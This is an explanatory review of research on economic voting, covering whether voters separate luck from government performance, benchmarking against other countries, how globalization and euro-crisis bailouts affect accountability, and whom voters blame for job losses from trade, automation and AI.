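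For example, a voter might think the opposition's other policies are better, by the equivalent of half a point of growth. If growth is two points above normal, that voter should keep the government in the first economy, where it contributed an estimated 1.0 point, and replace it in the second, where it contributed an estimated 0.2.

A voter who cares only about growth and expects the challenger to be average should re-elect any government with above-average growth, even if growth deserves little weight as evidence of competence. A 58% chance that the government is better than average is still higher than the challenger's even chance. A rational electorate may therefore vote largely on growth that is almost all luck.

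Duch and Stevenson's theory also depends on voters knowing roughly how much of the variation in growth comes from the government. In *What Do Voters Know about Economic Variation and Its Sources?* (2008), a chapter of *The Economic Vote*, they acknowledge good reason to doubt this. Alesina and Rosenthal's early work suggested that voters could learn little about the competence of those in office from swings in the US economy. Duch and Stevenson's theory also requires voters to notice changes in who makes economic decisions, such as when the Bank of England gained new powers in 1997.

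### Presidents and commodity prices

Latin American countries export raw materials and rely on foreign savings, so their growth follows commodity prices and US interest rates, which their presidents do not set. Campello and Zucco, in *Representation in Volatile Economies*, the introduction to their book on the region, report that these two factors largely account for presidents' popularity, electoral fortunes and early removal from office. They call the underlying mistake misattribution bias, a tendency to overestimate the incumbent's responsibility for the economy.

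Carlos Andrés Pérez governed Venezuela during the oil boom of the 1970s and left office popular. A decade later he won a second term on a promise to bring back the good times, but oil was cheap by then. Mass protests and two coup attempts followed, and Pérez lost the presidency before his term ended. In the 2000s, Chinese demand pushed up commodity prices while international interest rates were low, and presidents became popular across the region, among them the right-wing Álvaro Uribe in Colombia and the left-wing Hugo Chávez in Venezuela. When commodity prices fell after 2011, so did the ratings of leaders still in office.

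Some voters may have been judging how well each president handled the boom. But Uribe and Chávez had very different policies, and if the boom had revealed presidents' competence, it should have raised the standing of some and lowered that of others.

Telling voters about outside conditions does not seem to help much. In Campello and Zucco's survey experiments, only politically sophisticated people changed their assessments of the government after receiving this information, and only slightly. Experts also give too little weight to outside conditions. *The Economist* ran the headline "Brazil takes off" in November 2009 and "Has Brazil blown it?" less than four years later. Its articles mentioned commodity prices but focused on what Brazilians had done right or wrong.

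A boom can also lead to policies that observers then praise. Between 2006 and 2010, Ecuador's government revenue rose by seven percentage points of GDP, which made it easy to run a budget surplus before interest payments. An observer who credited the government with both the boom and the surplus would have counted the boom twice.

Campello and Zucco argue that votes based on results outside the incumbent's control neither encourage good policy nor select good presidents. This is true of the part of growth that comes from luck, but voters who respond to total growth still give a president some reason to add to it. Suppose a president stays in office if growth is above normal, and good policy adds one percentage point to growth. If luck has a standard deviation of 1 point, good policy raises the chance of staying in office from 50% to 84%. If the standard deviation is 3 points, good policy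 raises the chance only to 63%, a gain of 13 percentage points instead of 34.

Campello and Zucco propose reducing the role of luck through fiscal rules that make governments save in booms and spend in slumps. These rules would shield people's incomes from outside shocks, so growth would better reflect the government's performance. Campello and Zucco expect more from the rules than from informing voters, though they call the rules unproven.

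Voters outside Latin America also punish incumbents for bad luck. Hayes, Imai and Shelton (2014), in *Attribution Error in Economic Voting*, looked for this mistake in 72 democracies between 1990 and 2009. For each country, they averaged its trading partners' growth, weighting each partner by the country's exports to it as a share of GDP. If exports to the United States make up 20% of GDP, a two-point slowdown there lowers this index by 0.4 points. They then used the index to predict domestic growth, which gave them a component of growth that the country's government had not caused.

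When trade shocks lowered growth by one percentage point, the chance that the country's leader was replaced rose by 8.2 points, from an average of 58%. On average, voters did not distinguish between imported and domestic growth. They reacted less to imported growth where the media were freer, democracy was older and people were better educated, and the mistake largely disappeared in the countries where these conditions were strongest.

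The estimate assumes that a recession abroad affects leaders only by lowering growth at home. The estimate would be too high if, for instance, bad news from abroad also made voters gloomier about the future. Still, other research has found similar behavior among voters. Hayes and colleagues cite work by Justin Wolfers showing that governors of oil-producing US states were more likely to win re-election when oil prices were rising. Marx and colleagues relied on the same tendency when they studied elections under unfavorable oil prices.

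### Droughts and shark attacks

Economic growth depends on both luck and policy, so voters who respond to it might be reacting to something in the government's conduct that researchers have missed. Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels therefore studied calamities that no president could have caused. They argue that voters engage in blind retrospection, punishing incumbents for bad times whether or not there is a rational basis for blame.

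Achen and Bartels's largest study covered droughts and wet spells throughout the twentieth century. In *Statistics as If Politics Mattered* (2018), they explain that voters punished incumbents for these most of the time, though the effect varied a lot from one election to another.

Achen and Bartels's most famous case is a series of shark attacks that killed four people on or near the New Jersey shore in the summer of 1916. Tourists stayed away, and resorts had vacancy rates of 75% in high season. Woodrow Wilson was running for re-election that November, and some people blamed him for failing to deal with the sharks. Achen and Bartels compared four shore counties with the rest of New Jersey, adjusting for how each county had voted in 1912. They found that the attacks reduced Wilson's vote share along the shore by about three percentage points.

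In *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?*, Fowler and Hall (2016) tested this finding in several ways. They first collected all 97 recorded fatal shark attacks in the United States between 1872 and 2012, and compared the vote in affected counties with the vote in other counties of the same state. An attack reduced the vote for the president's party by an estimated 0.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.7. They tried ten versions of the analysis, varying which attacks they counted and which counties they treated as affected. Six showed a loss for the incumbent party and four showed a gain, and only one result was statistically significant.

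Achen and Bartels reply that they never expected shark attacks to matter in general. The 1916 attacks caused heavy economic losses, attracted enormous publicity and led people to blame the president, and few other attacks did any of this. They had also studied two disasters for which nobody explicitly blamed the incumbent, and found that voters did not punish the incumbent for either. This is a fair answer to the first test, but it narrows their claim considerably. If voters punish the government only when someone has persuaded them that it is at fault, their retrospection is not entirely blind, even if the accusation was wrong.

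The two sides also disagree about New Jersey. Achen and Bartels left out Essex County, where the local Democratic boss had fought Wilson in 1912, which made that year's vote a poor baseline. Fowler and Hall questioned this choice, but the estimate barely changes when they put the county back. Treating every coastal county as affected shrinks the estimate by about a third. Achen and Bartels object that this includes places such as Hudson County, which had docks and warehouses instead of beach resorts.

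In their last and most damaging test, Fowler and Hall repeated the comparison of coastal and inland counties in nearly 600 state elections without any shark attacks. In 32% of them, the gap was at least as large as in New Jersey, and in 27% it was statistically significant. A sound test would produce a significant result by chance only about 5% of the time. Evidently, coastal counties often swing differently from inland ones for reasons unrelated to sharks.

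Achen and Bartels reply that the sharks could have had an effect even if coastal swings also have other causes. They are right, but the test showed that a three-point gap in a single state deserves little confidence. The sharks may have reduced Wilson's vote in 1916, but the evidence is too weak to support general conclusions about voters. The drought study is stronger evidence because it covers many elections, and Fowler and Hall did not re-examine it. Research on irrelevant events still reaches conflicting conclusions, and *Beaches or Boarding?* (2026) has reopened the New Jersey case again.

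### What voters can learn from a disaster

Even a solid finding that incumbents lose votes because of disasters would not prove that voters are irrational. Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg (2018), in *Learning about Voter Rationality*, give the example of a hurricane, which no politician causes. The damage still depends on how well the government has maintained infrastructure and prepared for emergencies, so voters can learn something about the government from a storm that they could not see in calm weather.

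Suppose two-thirds of incumbents are good at their jobs, compared with half of challengers. Without a hurricane, voters re-elect every incumbent, because an incumbent is more likely to be good than a challenger. After a hurricane, voters know how well prepared the government was, so they keep the good incumbents and dismiss the rest. Hurricanes then lower the re-election rate from 100% to 67%, even though nobody blames the government for the weather. If only a third of incumbents were good, voters would dismiss them all without a hurricane and keep a third after one, so hurricanes would help incumbents.

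Why did earlier theory predict no effect at all? In the usual model, the result is

g = θ − ω + ε,

where θ is the politician's ability, ω is the severity of the disaster and ε is other luck. A disaster lowers every politician's result by the same amount. Voters who can see how severe it was simply add ω back and learn exactly what they would have learned without it. Ashworth and colleagues replace this with

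g = (θ − ω)^k + ε,

which is the same as before when k is 1. Take a good politician with an ability of 1.5 and a bad one with an ability of 1. The gap between their expected results shows how easily voters can tell them apart.

| k | Gap with no disaster | Gap with a disaster of severity 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.84 | 0.43 |

Disasters make good and bad politicians easier to tell apart when k is below 1 and harder to tell apart when k is above 1. Either change affects how rational voters behave. Voters learn nothing from a disaster only when k is exactly 1, and there is no particular reason to expect that value.

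The argument also complicates evidence about disaster relief. Hayes and colleagues cite a study of India in which droughts and other weather events affected elections, but vigorous relief spending reduced the damage to incumbents. According to Ashworth and colleagues, it is also premature to infer from this that voters judge governments sensibly, as many researchers would, because relief too changes what voters can learn.

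The hurricane example fits some shocks better than others. Voters can learn a good deal about a government's preparations from a flood or drought, but little about a president from a fatal shark attack. They learn nothing about a senator from a football result, which would make it a much cleaner test of whether voters are irrational. One well-known study found that college football results influence elections, but JOP Blog's *Irrelevant Events like College Football Games Do Not Likely Influence Elections* argues against it, and Fowler and Hall cite a reanalysis that concluded the finding was most likely a false positive.

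More rational voters would not necessarily get better government. Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita (2014) point out in *Is Voter Competence Good for Voters?* that politicians adapt to the voters they face. A better-informed electorate may lead politicians to choose worse policies or to act in ways that reveal less about their ability.

### Judging a government against its neighbors

Voters could filter out some of the luck in economic growth by benchmarking, which means judging their country's results against those of other countries. If a worldwide recession cuts growth by three points everywhere, growth at home looks poor, but the gap between home and abroad stays the same.

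In the economy where luck has a variance of 9, the best weight on growth is only 0.1. Suppose that 8 of the 9 comes from worldwide shocks that hit every country equally, and the remaining 1 from local luck. Subtracting the average growth of many other countries removes the worldwide part and raises the best weight to 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5. Subtracting the growth of a single neighbor raises it only to 0.25, because the difference also reflects that country's own luck and government.

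Kayser and Peress (2012), in *Benchmarking across Borders*, argue that voters do make such comparisons. They split each country's growth into a part it shared with other countries and a part of its own, and found that voters responded only to the second. With G for growth at home and W for growth elsewhere, the regression is

ΔV = a + r(G − W) + sW + ε,

where r is the effect of relative growth and s is the effect of growth that everyone shares. If growth is 1% at home and 3% abroad, voters who benchmark fully (r = 1, s = 0) take two points off the government's vote. Voters who look only at home (r = 1, s = 1) add one point.

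Both kinds of voter have the same r, so a clear effect of relative growth is not enough to establish benchmarking. Rearranging the equation makes this easier to see:

ΔV = a + rG + (s − r)W + ε.

Voters benchmark only if the government loses votes when growth abroad improves and growth at home stays the same, which requires s to be smaller than r. That difference is hard to estimate because worldwide booms and slumps are few, and each affects many elections at once.

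More direct evidence comes from surveys. Park (2023), in *How does economic openness affect the relative economic voting?*, cites research showing that Danes pay particular attention to how their economy compares with Sweden's, and that British and Turkish voters respond to comparisons with other countries. But Park's own analysis of 156 elections in 29 countries found that relative growth had no effect on the vote in countries that traded little, which suggests that benchmarking is far from universal.

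Hayes and colleagues raise the more basic objection that benchmarking does not guarantee that voters credit governments only for results they caused. Suppose Brazil depends on American trade, so a slowdown in the United States hurts it but barely affects Uruguay. Uruguayans who compare themselves with Brazil will reward their government for avoiding a slump, even though it did nothing to prevent one. Subtracting the neighbors' growth from a country's own removes only the luck that the countries share equally.

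Their results support this. Even after adjusting for anything that affected all countries in the same year, including worldwide booms and slumps, they found that voters punished leaders for recessions that came from particular trading partners. Kayser and Peress may therefore be right that voters forgive a global slump, even though voters in many countries still blame their governments for other kinds of bad luck.

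Voters can also choose the comparison that favors their side. If a country has vaccinated 50% of its adults, while one neighbor has vaccinated 40% and another 60%, a government supporter can compare it with the first neighbor and an opponent with the second. Both comparisons are accurate, but neither person has learned anything that might change their mind.

Michael Becher, Sylvain Brouard and Daniel Stegmueller ran survey experiments in France, Germany and the United Kingdom during the COVID-19 pandemic to test whether people choose comparisons that match their existing view of the government. Some respondents could choose which comparison to see, and others were given one. In all three countries, those who could choose tended to pick comparisons that matched their view, even though the comparisons carried no party labels. Experiments that give people a benchmark may therefore overstate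 how much benchmarking helps voters in ordinary life, where they or their preferred media choose the comparison.

Proximity, as well as partisanship, seems to influence that choice. In a survey in Mexico, respondents preferred to compare their municipality with others nearby, according to *Which Comparison Counts?* (2026). Nearby places are useful benchmarks because they are often affected by the same events outside their governments' control. But they may also be badly run in the same ways, and residents could then conclude that their own government was doing as well as anyone could expect.

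If voters can't separate luck from the government's performance, a regression of votes on growth will not reveal this failure. Suppose that in two countries each point of growth adds one point to the government's vote, so the economic vote is equally strong in both. If governments account for half of the variation in growth in the first country and a tenth in the second, then luck accounts for half of the growth-related variation in support in the first country and nine-tenths in the second.

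## Open economies and global firms

Openness to the world economy can reduce a government's influence over results in two ways. It exposes the country to more shocks from abroad, and it narrows the government's room to maneuver, the range of policies it can choose from given markets, treaties and firms. If policy and luck start out mattering equally for growth, halving the standard deviation of policy's contribution and doubling that of luck's cuts the control share from half to about 6%.

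### How openness narrows the choice

Trade makes some economic policies less effective, and trade agreements rule out others. Suppose a government fights a slump by giving households money worth 1% of GDP. If they spend a tenth of it on imports, domestic firms receive 0.9% of GDP, but if they spend half of it on imports, domestic firms receive 0.5% and the rest supports jobs abroad. Trade agreements usually stop the government from using tariffs to keep that money at home, and governments mostly obey them. Schneider and Thomson (2026), in *Promises made, promises kept?*, point out that the European Commission rarely has to take a member state to court, because a formal letter is usually enough.

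Mobile capital raises the cost of policies that investors dislike. If a government owes 100% of GDP and refinances a fifth of its debt each year, a rise of two percentage points in the interest rate investors demand adds 0.4% of GDP to its annual interest bill in the first year and 2% by the fifth. A government that can't borrow from investors may have to turn to official lenders such as the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which set conditions on taxes and spending. Multinational firms can put similar pressure on governments when they can credibly threaten to invest elsewhere.

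These limits are looser than they may sound. Schneider and Thomson describe 64 interviews that the political scientist Layna Mosley held with fund managers in London and Frankfurt. The managers paid close attention to inflation and government deficits, but much less to how governments spent money. Park adds that some of the biggest governments and most generous social programs are in countries that depend heavily on trade. Many governments have lost control of interest and exchange rates but can still do a good deal to promote employment.

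Campaign promises offer a more direct test. Schneider and Thomson checked more than 7,000 promises that parties in 12 countries made before entering government. Parties kept fewer of them in more open economies, as the same researchers had also reported in *Globalization and Promissory Representation* (2023). The effect was largest for economic promises and for center-left parties, whose plans are furthest from what investors and large firms tend to want. This comparison can't fully rule out other differences between open and closed economies as the cause, but it suggests that openness limits what governments do as well as what they can plausibly claim to control.

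### Real limits and convenient excuses

Politicians also have good reason to exaggerate their lack of control. Between 2010 and 2017, Britain's Conservatives repeatedly pledged to cut net migration to the tens of thousands. By 2015 it was over 330,000, and ministers blamed the country's ties to the European and world economies. European Union (EU) rules prevented ministers from capping arrivals from other member states, but ministers controlled visas for everyone else, and net migration rose much higher after Britain left the EU.

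A government's claim that it was constrained is an excuse if another government could have acted differently under the same treaties and market conditions. Even a real constraint may be partly the government's own doing. For example, a government that borrows heavily in good years may have to accept its lenders' terms in a crisis, and voters can reasonably blame it for ending up in that position.

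Voters disagree about how much power governments have. Hellwig, in *Globalization and Mass Politics*, cites a 2008 Pew survey in which more than half of Americans thought the federal government could manage the economy effectively, while 40% thought its ties to the global economy limited what it could do. News coverage may affect these beliefs. *Mass Media and the Attribution of Blame for Globalization* uses French survey data from 1992–93 and finds signs that the media can shift blame from the government to international forces.

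If voters accept the excuse, the economic vote will weaken even if the government has lost no power. Election results alone can't show whether this has happened or whether voters have correctly noticed a loss of control.

### Does openness weaken the economic vote?

*Voting in open economies* (Hellwig and Samuels 2007) provides the best-known evidence that exposure to the world economy weakens the connection between economic performance and support for incumbents. It uses elections in 75 countries over 27 years, all before the 2008 financial crisis. According to *Perceptions of Competence and the European Economic Crisis* (Chiozza and Manzetti 2015), Hellwig and Samuels thought voters' perceptions were the more likely explanation but acknowledged that their data could not separate perceptions from real constraints.

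They hypothesize that openness should weaken the effect of growth on the vote, whereas clarity of responsibility should strengthen it. As a hypothetical example, a point of growth might add 0.9 points to the incumbent's vote in a country where trade equals 20% of GDP, but 0.5 points where it equals 100%.

Fernández-Albertos (2006) found a more limited effect in surveys from 15 European countries. Voters' expectations about employment affected their choices more in less open countries, but their expectations about the economy in general mattered regardless of openness. Voters also seemed to accept openness as an excuse only from left-wing governments. Those governments' supporters may be more willing to blame global markets, or the excuse may more often be true for the left, which would fit Schneider and Thomson's finding that openness obstructs center-left parties the most.

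The main challenge to these results comes from *Economic vote and globalization before and during the Great Recession* (Giuliani 2019), which covers 168 elections in 38 EU and OECD democracies, 83 of them between 2000 and 2007 and 85 between 2008 and 2015. It relates the governing parties' combined vote to the unemployment rate and uses two indices of globalization, an economic one covering trade and finance and a political one covering ties such as treaties, membership of international organizations and foreign embassies.

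| Type of country | Effect of an extra point of unemployment, 2000–2007 | Effect of an extra point of unemployment, 2008–2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Low economic globalization | Loss of votes | No clear effect |
| High economic globalization | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Low political globalization | Loss of votes | No clear effect |
| High political globalization | No clear effect | Loss of about 1 point |

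Before the 2008 crisis, governments in the least globalized countries lost between one and four points of the vote for each extra point of unemployment. Giuliani found no detectable loss in the most globalized countries. After 2008, economic globalization no longer made any clear difference, and political globalization increased the punishment. Governments in countries that used the euro were likewise better protected from the electoral effects of a poor economy before 2008 and more exposed afterwards.

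Giuliani's results for the years before 2008 therefore agree with those of Hellwig and Samuels. The conflict is over the later years, and much of it concerns political ties, which most earlier studies did not measure separately from trade and capital flows. The samples also differ, since Giuliani's countries were all economically advanced and many belonged to the EU, where the crisis made people angry about membership itself.

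Giuliani describes voters in closely connected countries as over-reacting to the economy. The results show that they reacted more strongly, but whether that was an over-reaction depends on how much of the unemployment their governments had caused. Voters may have punished governments more because they feared that the crisis would spread from neighboring countries. They may also have reasonably judged that their governments had left their countries vulnerable.

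Other studies also cast doubt on the idea that openness steadily weakens the economic vote. Dassonneville and Lewis-Beck followed seven European countries from 1950 and found that, as trade increased, the effect of growth on the vote stayed about the same. Stephen Fisher, whose work Giuliani cites, found in surveys from many countries that voting on the government's performance became stronger with globalization. According to Park, Jack Vowles found in surveys from 40 countries that people in more globalized economies were just as likely as others to think it matters who is in power.

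Part of the disagreement may come from using total growth to measure performance. Kayser and Peress suggest that the media report a country's economy by comparing it with others. Open economies tend to rise and fall together, so voters there would see smaller gaps between their own country and its neighbors. They would have less reason to punish their government, though they would be as willing as other voters to punish one that fell behind.

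Park disputes the premise, finding that across 30 countries since the 1980s, the gap between a country's growth and that of the countries its media compare it with was no smaller where the economy was more open. Park also found that this gap affected votes more in open economies, perhaps because people there hear more about other countries. This may be compatible with Hellwig and Samuels's finding, since voters in open economies may give less weight to total growth because they pay more attention to how their country compares with others.

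### What happens when voters hear the excuse

Experiments can test the excuse directly, because researchers decide who hears it. *Open for Politics?* (Jensen and Rosas 2019) combines the idea that voters blame governments for bad results more than they credit them for good ones with the idea that voters make allowances for how much an open economy limits a government's control. Together, these suggest that openness should reduce blame for a slump but leave credit for a boom unchanged. For example, a government's approval might fall ten points in a recession if the economy is closed and six if it is open, but rise four points in a boom in either case.

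Three survey experiments in the United States and Canada in 2014 and 2015 strongly supported the first idea. They found mixed evidence on openness, which reduced blame somewhat in the United States but not in Canada.

That is surprising because Canada depends much more on trade, which should make the excuse more believable there. Canadians may already have taken openness into account, so a reminder would change little. They may also think that coping with the world economy is part of a Canadian government's job.

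Schneider and Thomson found that an outside shock can even lead people to punish a politician more severely for breaking a clear promise. In the spring of 2024, they told American respondents about an imaginary politician who had made either a clear or a vague statement about corporate taxes, and who then voted for or against that position. Half of the respondents also heard about a global economic shock. Respondents were more lenient when the original promise was vague.

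Voters may accept that no government could have prevented a recession and still object to a politician who made a promise without allowing for one. The same pattern appears in real elections. In 69 elections in 14 Western democracies, governing parties that broke more of their promises lost more votes, and the penalty was larger in more open economies. Openness therefore seems to make promises harder to keep and to increase the electoral penalty for breaking them, which gives parties a reason to make vaguer promises. Vague promises give voters less to judge a government by.

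### Changing governments under the same lenders

The euro crisis is the hardest test of whether voters excuse a government that has few policy choices. From 2010, several euro countries could no longer borrow at affordable rates. Other European governments and the IMF lent them money in installments, on condition that they carried out agreed spending cuts, tax rises and reforms. As euro members, they also could not devalue their currency.

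Voters in the first three countries to take these loans punished the governing party at the next election.

| Country | Party that took the loan | Vote at the previous election | Vote at the next election | Main party in the next government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | Pasok | 44% (2009) | 13% (May 2012) | New Democracy |
| Ireland | Fianna Fáil | 42% (2007) | 17% (2011) | Fine Gael |
| Portugal | Socialists | 37% (2009) | 28% (2011) | Social Democrats |

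The new governments answered to the same lenders and continued broadly the same programs. In Portugal, the main opposition party had endorsed the loan conditions before the election. Greece's New Democracy had opposed the first loan but supported the second before taking office. Pasok, the party voters had punished most heavily, joined the new Greek government as a junior partner.

The political scientist Sonia Alonso argues that the crisis divided the euro area's core from its periphery in government autonomy and democratic legitimacy as well as in economic recovery. Established parties also lost support in the countries that had lent the money, where their average vote share fell from 60% to 48%, according to research by Rubén Ruiz-Rufino reported by King's College London (2021). Ruiz-Rufino attributes part of the general decline to voters learning that politicians put international commitments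 ahead of voters' demands. Because established parties declined in the lending countries too, bailout conditions cannot explain all of their losses in the borrowing countries.

*Government constraints and economic voting in Greece*, by Spyros Kosmidis, used quarterly polls from 2000 to 2012 and found that Greeks shifted responsibility for the economy from the EU to their own government after the first loan agreement. Economic conditions then had a larger effect on support for the governing party. If voters excused governments for lacking control, this effect should have become smaller.

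Kosmidis (2018), in *International Constraints and Electoral Decisions*, followed this up with a survey experiment in Greece as the second loan program was about to end. The experiment changed how much control respondents thought their government had over the economy and who they thought was responsible for it, but the economic vote was equally strong in every group. Greeks could evidently recognize that their government had little choice and still vote against it over the economy.

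Voters may have been angry about the loss of control itself, or about how their leaders had negotiated with the lenders. They could also have been sensibly punishing the government for the decisions that had led to the loan. Pasok had a particular grievance about being blamed for those decisions, since New Democracy had governed for the five years before the crisis broke.

### Voting on direction and defiance

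Chiozza and Manzetti conclude that voters in globalized democracies discount the present economy if a leader seems to be taking the country towards a better future. They analyzed a Pew survey of eight European countries from March and April 2012. About 84% of Germans thought Angela Merkel was handling the crisis well, while no more than a third of Greeks, Poles and Czechs said the same of their own leaders. People who thought their country was going in the right direction tended to approve of its leader even if they considered the economy bad.

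The evidence for that conclusion is fairly weak. One of its main measures is whether people were satisfied with how things were going in their country, which is close to asking whether they approved of the government. Supporters of the governing party would probably answer both questions favorably. The survey also measured approval instead of votes, and Greece's prime minister at the time, Lucas Papademos, was an unelected former central banker.

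*A Model of Electoral Accountability and Union Secession under Supranational Policy Constraints* (Konstantinidis 2025) suggests that when voters cannot learn much from results, they may look at what leaders try to do. Greece's election of September 2015 inspired the model. The left-wing party Syriza had come to power that January promising to end austerity. It fought the lenders for months, then gave in and accepted a third loan program. It won again in September with 35.5% of the vote, less than one point below its January result.

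A simple example shows why voters might reward a government that challenges its lenders and fails. Suppose that half of all politicians share the public's opposition to austerity, and that four in five of these would challenge the lenders if in office, compared with one in five of the other politicians. A voter who sees the government challenge the lenders can then be 80% confident that it is on the public's side. If the lenders would have defeated any government, the failure gives the voter no reason to lower that estimate. But once the other politicians learn to challenge the lenders just as often for show, a challenge no longer helps voters distinguish the two groups, and the estimate falls back to 50%.

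Konstantinidis offers a theory of such voting but does not test it, and the Greek result has other explanations. Syriza had been in office for only eight months, and its main rivals had accepted the earlier loans. Many Greeks did not vote. Syriza lost power in 2019, after the loan programs had ended.

Greek elections produced misleading signals in both directions during these years. In 2012 and January 2015, voters removed the governing parties during a deep slump. Judged by defeat rates and the economic vote, voters firmly controlled their government, yet the lenders' conditions remained. In September 2015, the incumbent survived a terrible economic record, which looks like a failure of accountability by the same measures. Voters may have kept Syriza because they had learned that replacing a government would not end austerity. Giuliani's data include the Greek defeats but omit the September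 2015 election because it followed so soon after the previous one.

In *Beyond Conditionality*, Catherine Moury and Alexandre Afonso examine why later governments in Southern Europe reversed some crisis policies and kept others. They argue that the outcome depended on pressure from voters on one side and from creditors, international institutions and financial markets on the other. An election that changed little while a loan program was in force could still influence which cuts remained after the program ended.

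### When a company makes the decision

A company that opens or closes a plant is not accountable to voters, but the local effects can still influence how people vote. Giuliani cites work by Bradford Jensen, Dennis Quinn and Stephen Weymouth on American presidential elections. They found that the incumbent party lost votes in counties with many low-skilled manufacturing workers, who are vulnerable to imports, and gained votes in counties with many highly skilled workers in export industries. Voters therefore seem to reward and punish presidents for the effects of world markets on local employers.

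Earlier research by Yotam Margalit used American data on individual plants and came closer to isolating companies' decisions. The president lost more votes over local jobs that went to foreign competition, and especially over jobs that firms moved abroad, than over jobs lost for other reasons. If voters excused governments for global firms' decisions, the president should have lost fewer votes over jobs moved abroad than over other job losses. Voters may think a president could have prevented these losses through trade policy, or they may expect protection from foreign competition in particular.

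Losing votes over plant closures gives governments a reason to compete for plants, but competition does not necessarily save jobs overall. Suppose a firm plans to close one of two equally productive factories in different countries. One factory closes whether neither government offers a subsidy or both offer $100 million, but in the second case the firm also collects $100 million for keeping the other open. The government of the country where the factory closes loses votes in both cases, even though it did everything it could to prevent the closure in the second.

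Governments have more control over what happens to the workers. Margalit found that between 2000 and 2004, job losses reduced the president's vote less in places where the government had approved more of the affected workers for retraining and income support. Voters responded to how the government treated these workers, even though they could not remove the managers who had moved the jobs.

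## Blame for automation and for decisions made by algorithms

Margalit's plant data show that presidents lose votes when firms move jobs abroad. When a firm replaces workers with software, there is no foreign competitor to blame, so voters might blame the firm, the government that let it happen, or nobody. AI can also affect accountability more directly, when officials let an automated system make or shape public decisions such as who gets bail or welfare benefits. A minister can plausibly deny having a say in which jobs a company automates, but not in which systems the minister's own department uses.

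### Jobs lost to robots, blamed on trade

Automation changed American working life long before ChatGPT. *Automation and Public Policy Preferences* (Ladreit 2022) cites an estimate that automation accounts for 50% to 70% of the rise in US wage inequality between 1980 and 2016. Yet few voters treated it as a political issue. When the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, asked people in 2016 to name the country's most important problem, only three of 3,650 answers mentioned automation or technology.

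Mutz (2021), in *(Mis)Attributing the Causes of American Job Loss*, concluded that in public discourse as of 2018, lost manufacturing jobs were attributed mainly to trade rather than automation. Her two experiments showed that the cause people blame has important consequences for their opinions.

In the 2016 survey, workers whose occupations were easier to automate were more opposed to free trade agreements and immigration, even after adjusting for education, income and party. The pattern held among workers such as teachers and restaurant servers, whose jobs barely compete with imports. This suggests that the threat of automation turns workers against foreigners, but at-risk occupations differ from others in many ways. Also, employed people whose jobs were already heavily automated were no more hostile to immigration and were somewhat more favorable to trade.

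If people have mistaken the cause, correcting them should change their views. Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) describes three studies in which the political scientist Baobao Zhang told people about automation's threat to jobs, but their views on trade and immigration did not change. Ladreit got a different result from people who said that robots or foreign competition had displaced them. When they read about layoffs with no stated cause, they supported tariffs and immigration limits more than others did, but not when they read that machines were the cause. This result covers only part of her sample, so it is weaker evidence than Zhang's three studies.

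Some voters may know that automation caused job losses and still prefer to restrict trade. Chaudoin and Mangini (2021), in *Why Populists Neglect Automation*, argue that economic nationalists hesitate to restrict high-tech automation because it helps industries in which their country is strong.

In 2018, Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen compared local labor markets in the United States and found that Donald Trump did better in 2016 where workers were more exposed to robots. They calculated that Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would have voted for Hillary Clinton if exposure had not grown in the years just before the election. If they are right, robots caused the presidency to change parties. But Trump was both the challenger to the governing party and the candidate who promised to restrict trade, so the result doesn't show whether people were voting against the incumbent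 party or for tariffs.

### Whom voters hold responsible for jobs lost to AI

Few people who have lost a job blame AI for it. In the summer of 2025, Verasight's *Few people pin job losses directly on AI* reported a survey of 139 Americans who had lost a job in the past year. When asked "Do you believe AI or automation played a role in your job loss?", about 73% said no, 14% were unsure, 9% said AI had reduced the need for their role, and 4% said it had replaced them. The margin of error is about ten percentage points because the sample is small.

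A year later, Axios' *Youth poll* (2026) found that 27% of Americans aged 18 to 34 believed that they or someone they knew had lost a job because an employer had replaced them with AI. This question produces high percentages even when such losses are rare. If 3% of people had lost a job this way and each respondent's answer covered ten people, about 26% would say yes.

Many more people expect losses in the future. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that 70% of Americans thought AI would reduce the number of job opportunities. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten Americans think the government should prioritize protecting US workers. According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), 67% in the same poll disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, but few thought either party had an advantage on the issue.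 Voters who distrust both parties on AI have a reason to punish the incumbent but little reason to expect the challenger to do better.

The wording of some polls encourages people to blame the government. Blue Rose Research (2026), a Democratic polling firm, asked voters how concerned they were that the government had no plan to shield workers from "job losses driven by AI". Nearly four in five were concerned, Gizmodo reports, although AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues in importance. The question assumes both that AI will destroy jobs and that the government has no plan. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from ITIF, a think tank that generally favors new technology, objects to other questions in the survey because they make people choose between helping workers and letting tech companies profit.

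None of these polls measures whom people blame for jobs lost to AI. People may want the government to help without blaming it, just as they may expect help after a flood without thinking the government caused it.

Experiments come closer to measuring blame. In 2022, Ladreit showed 2,977 Americans a news story about a food manufacturer laying off 20% of its workers. Some were also told that machines would take over part of the production. This detail made people more likely to think the firm was justified, but did not increase their support for government intervention. Nearly three-quarters already supported retraining and financial help when the story gave no cause, which left limited room for an increase. The story also made people more worried about American jobs in general, but not about their own. Office workers who watch a chatbot do their tasks might react differently from people reading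 about a food factory.

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Among those who read no political message, 66% expected AI to reduce employment and 64% wanted politicians to intervene. Reading a pessimistic statement about automation and AI, written as if by a politician, raised demand for intervention by 6.7 percentage points. Optimistic or balanced statements lowered willingness to sign a petition on the subject by about three percentage points. About 43% of the whole sample said they would sign one, but only about 3% did.

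Battiston and colleagues also cite an experiment by Sophie Borwein and others in which offshoring increased support for candidates who promised to protect workers, but automation and AI did not have the same effect.

### An election during an AI hiring boom

The best evidence from an actual election concerns jobs that AI created. *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption* (Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues, 2025) uses millions of US job advertisements to measure how much AI tightened each county's labor market. It combines the surge in AI hiring after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with differences in the mix of occupations across counties, and looks at how the presidential vote changed between 2020 and 2024.

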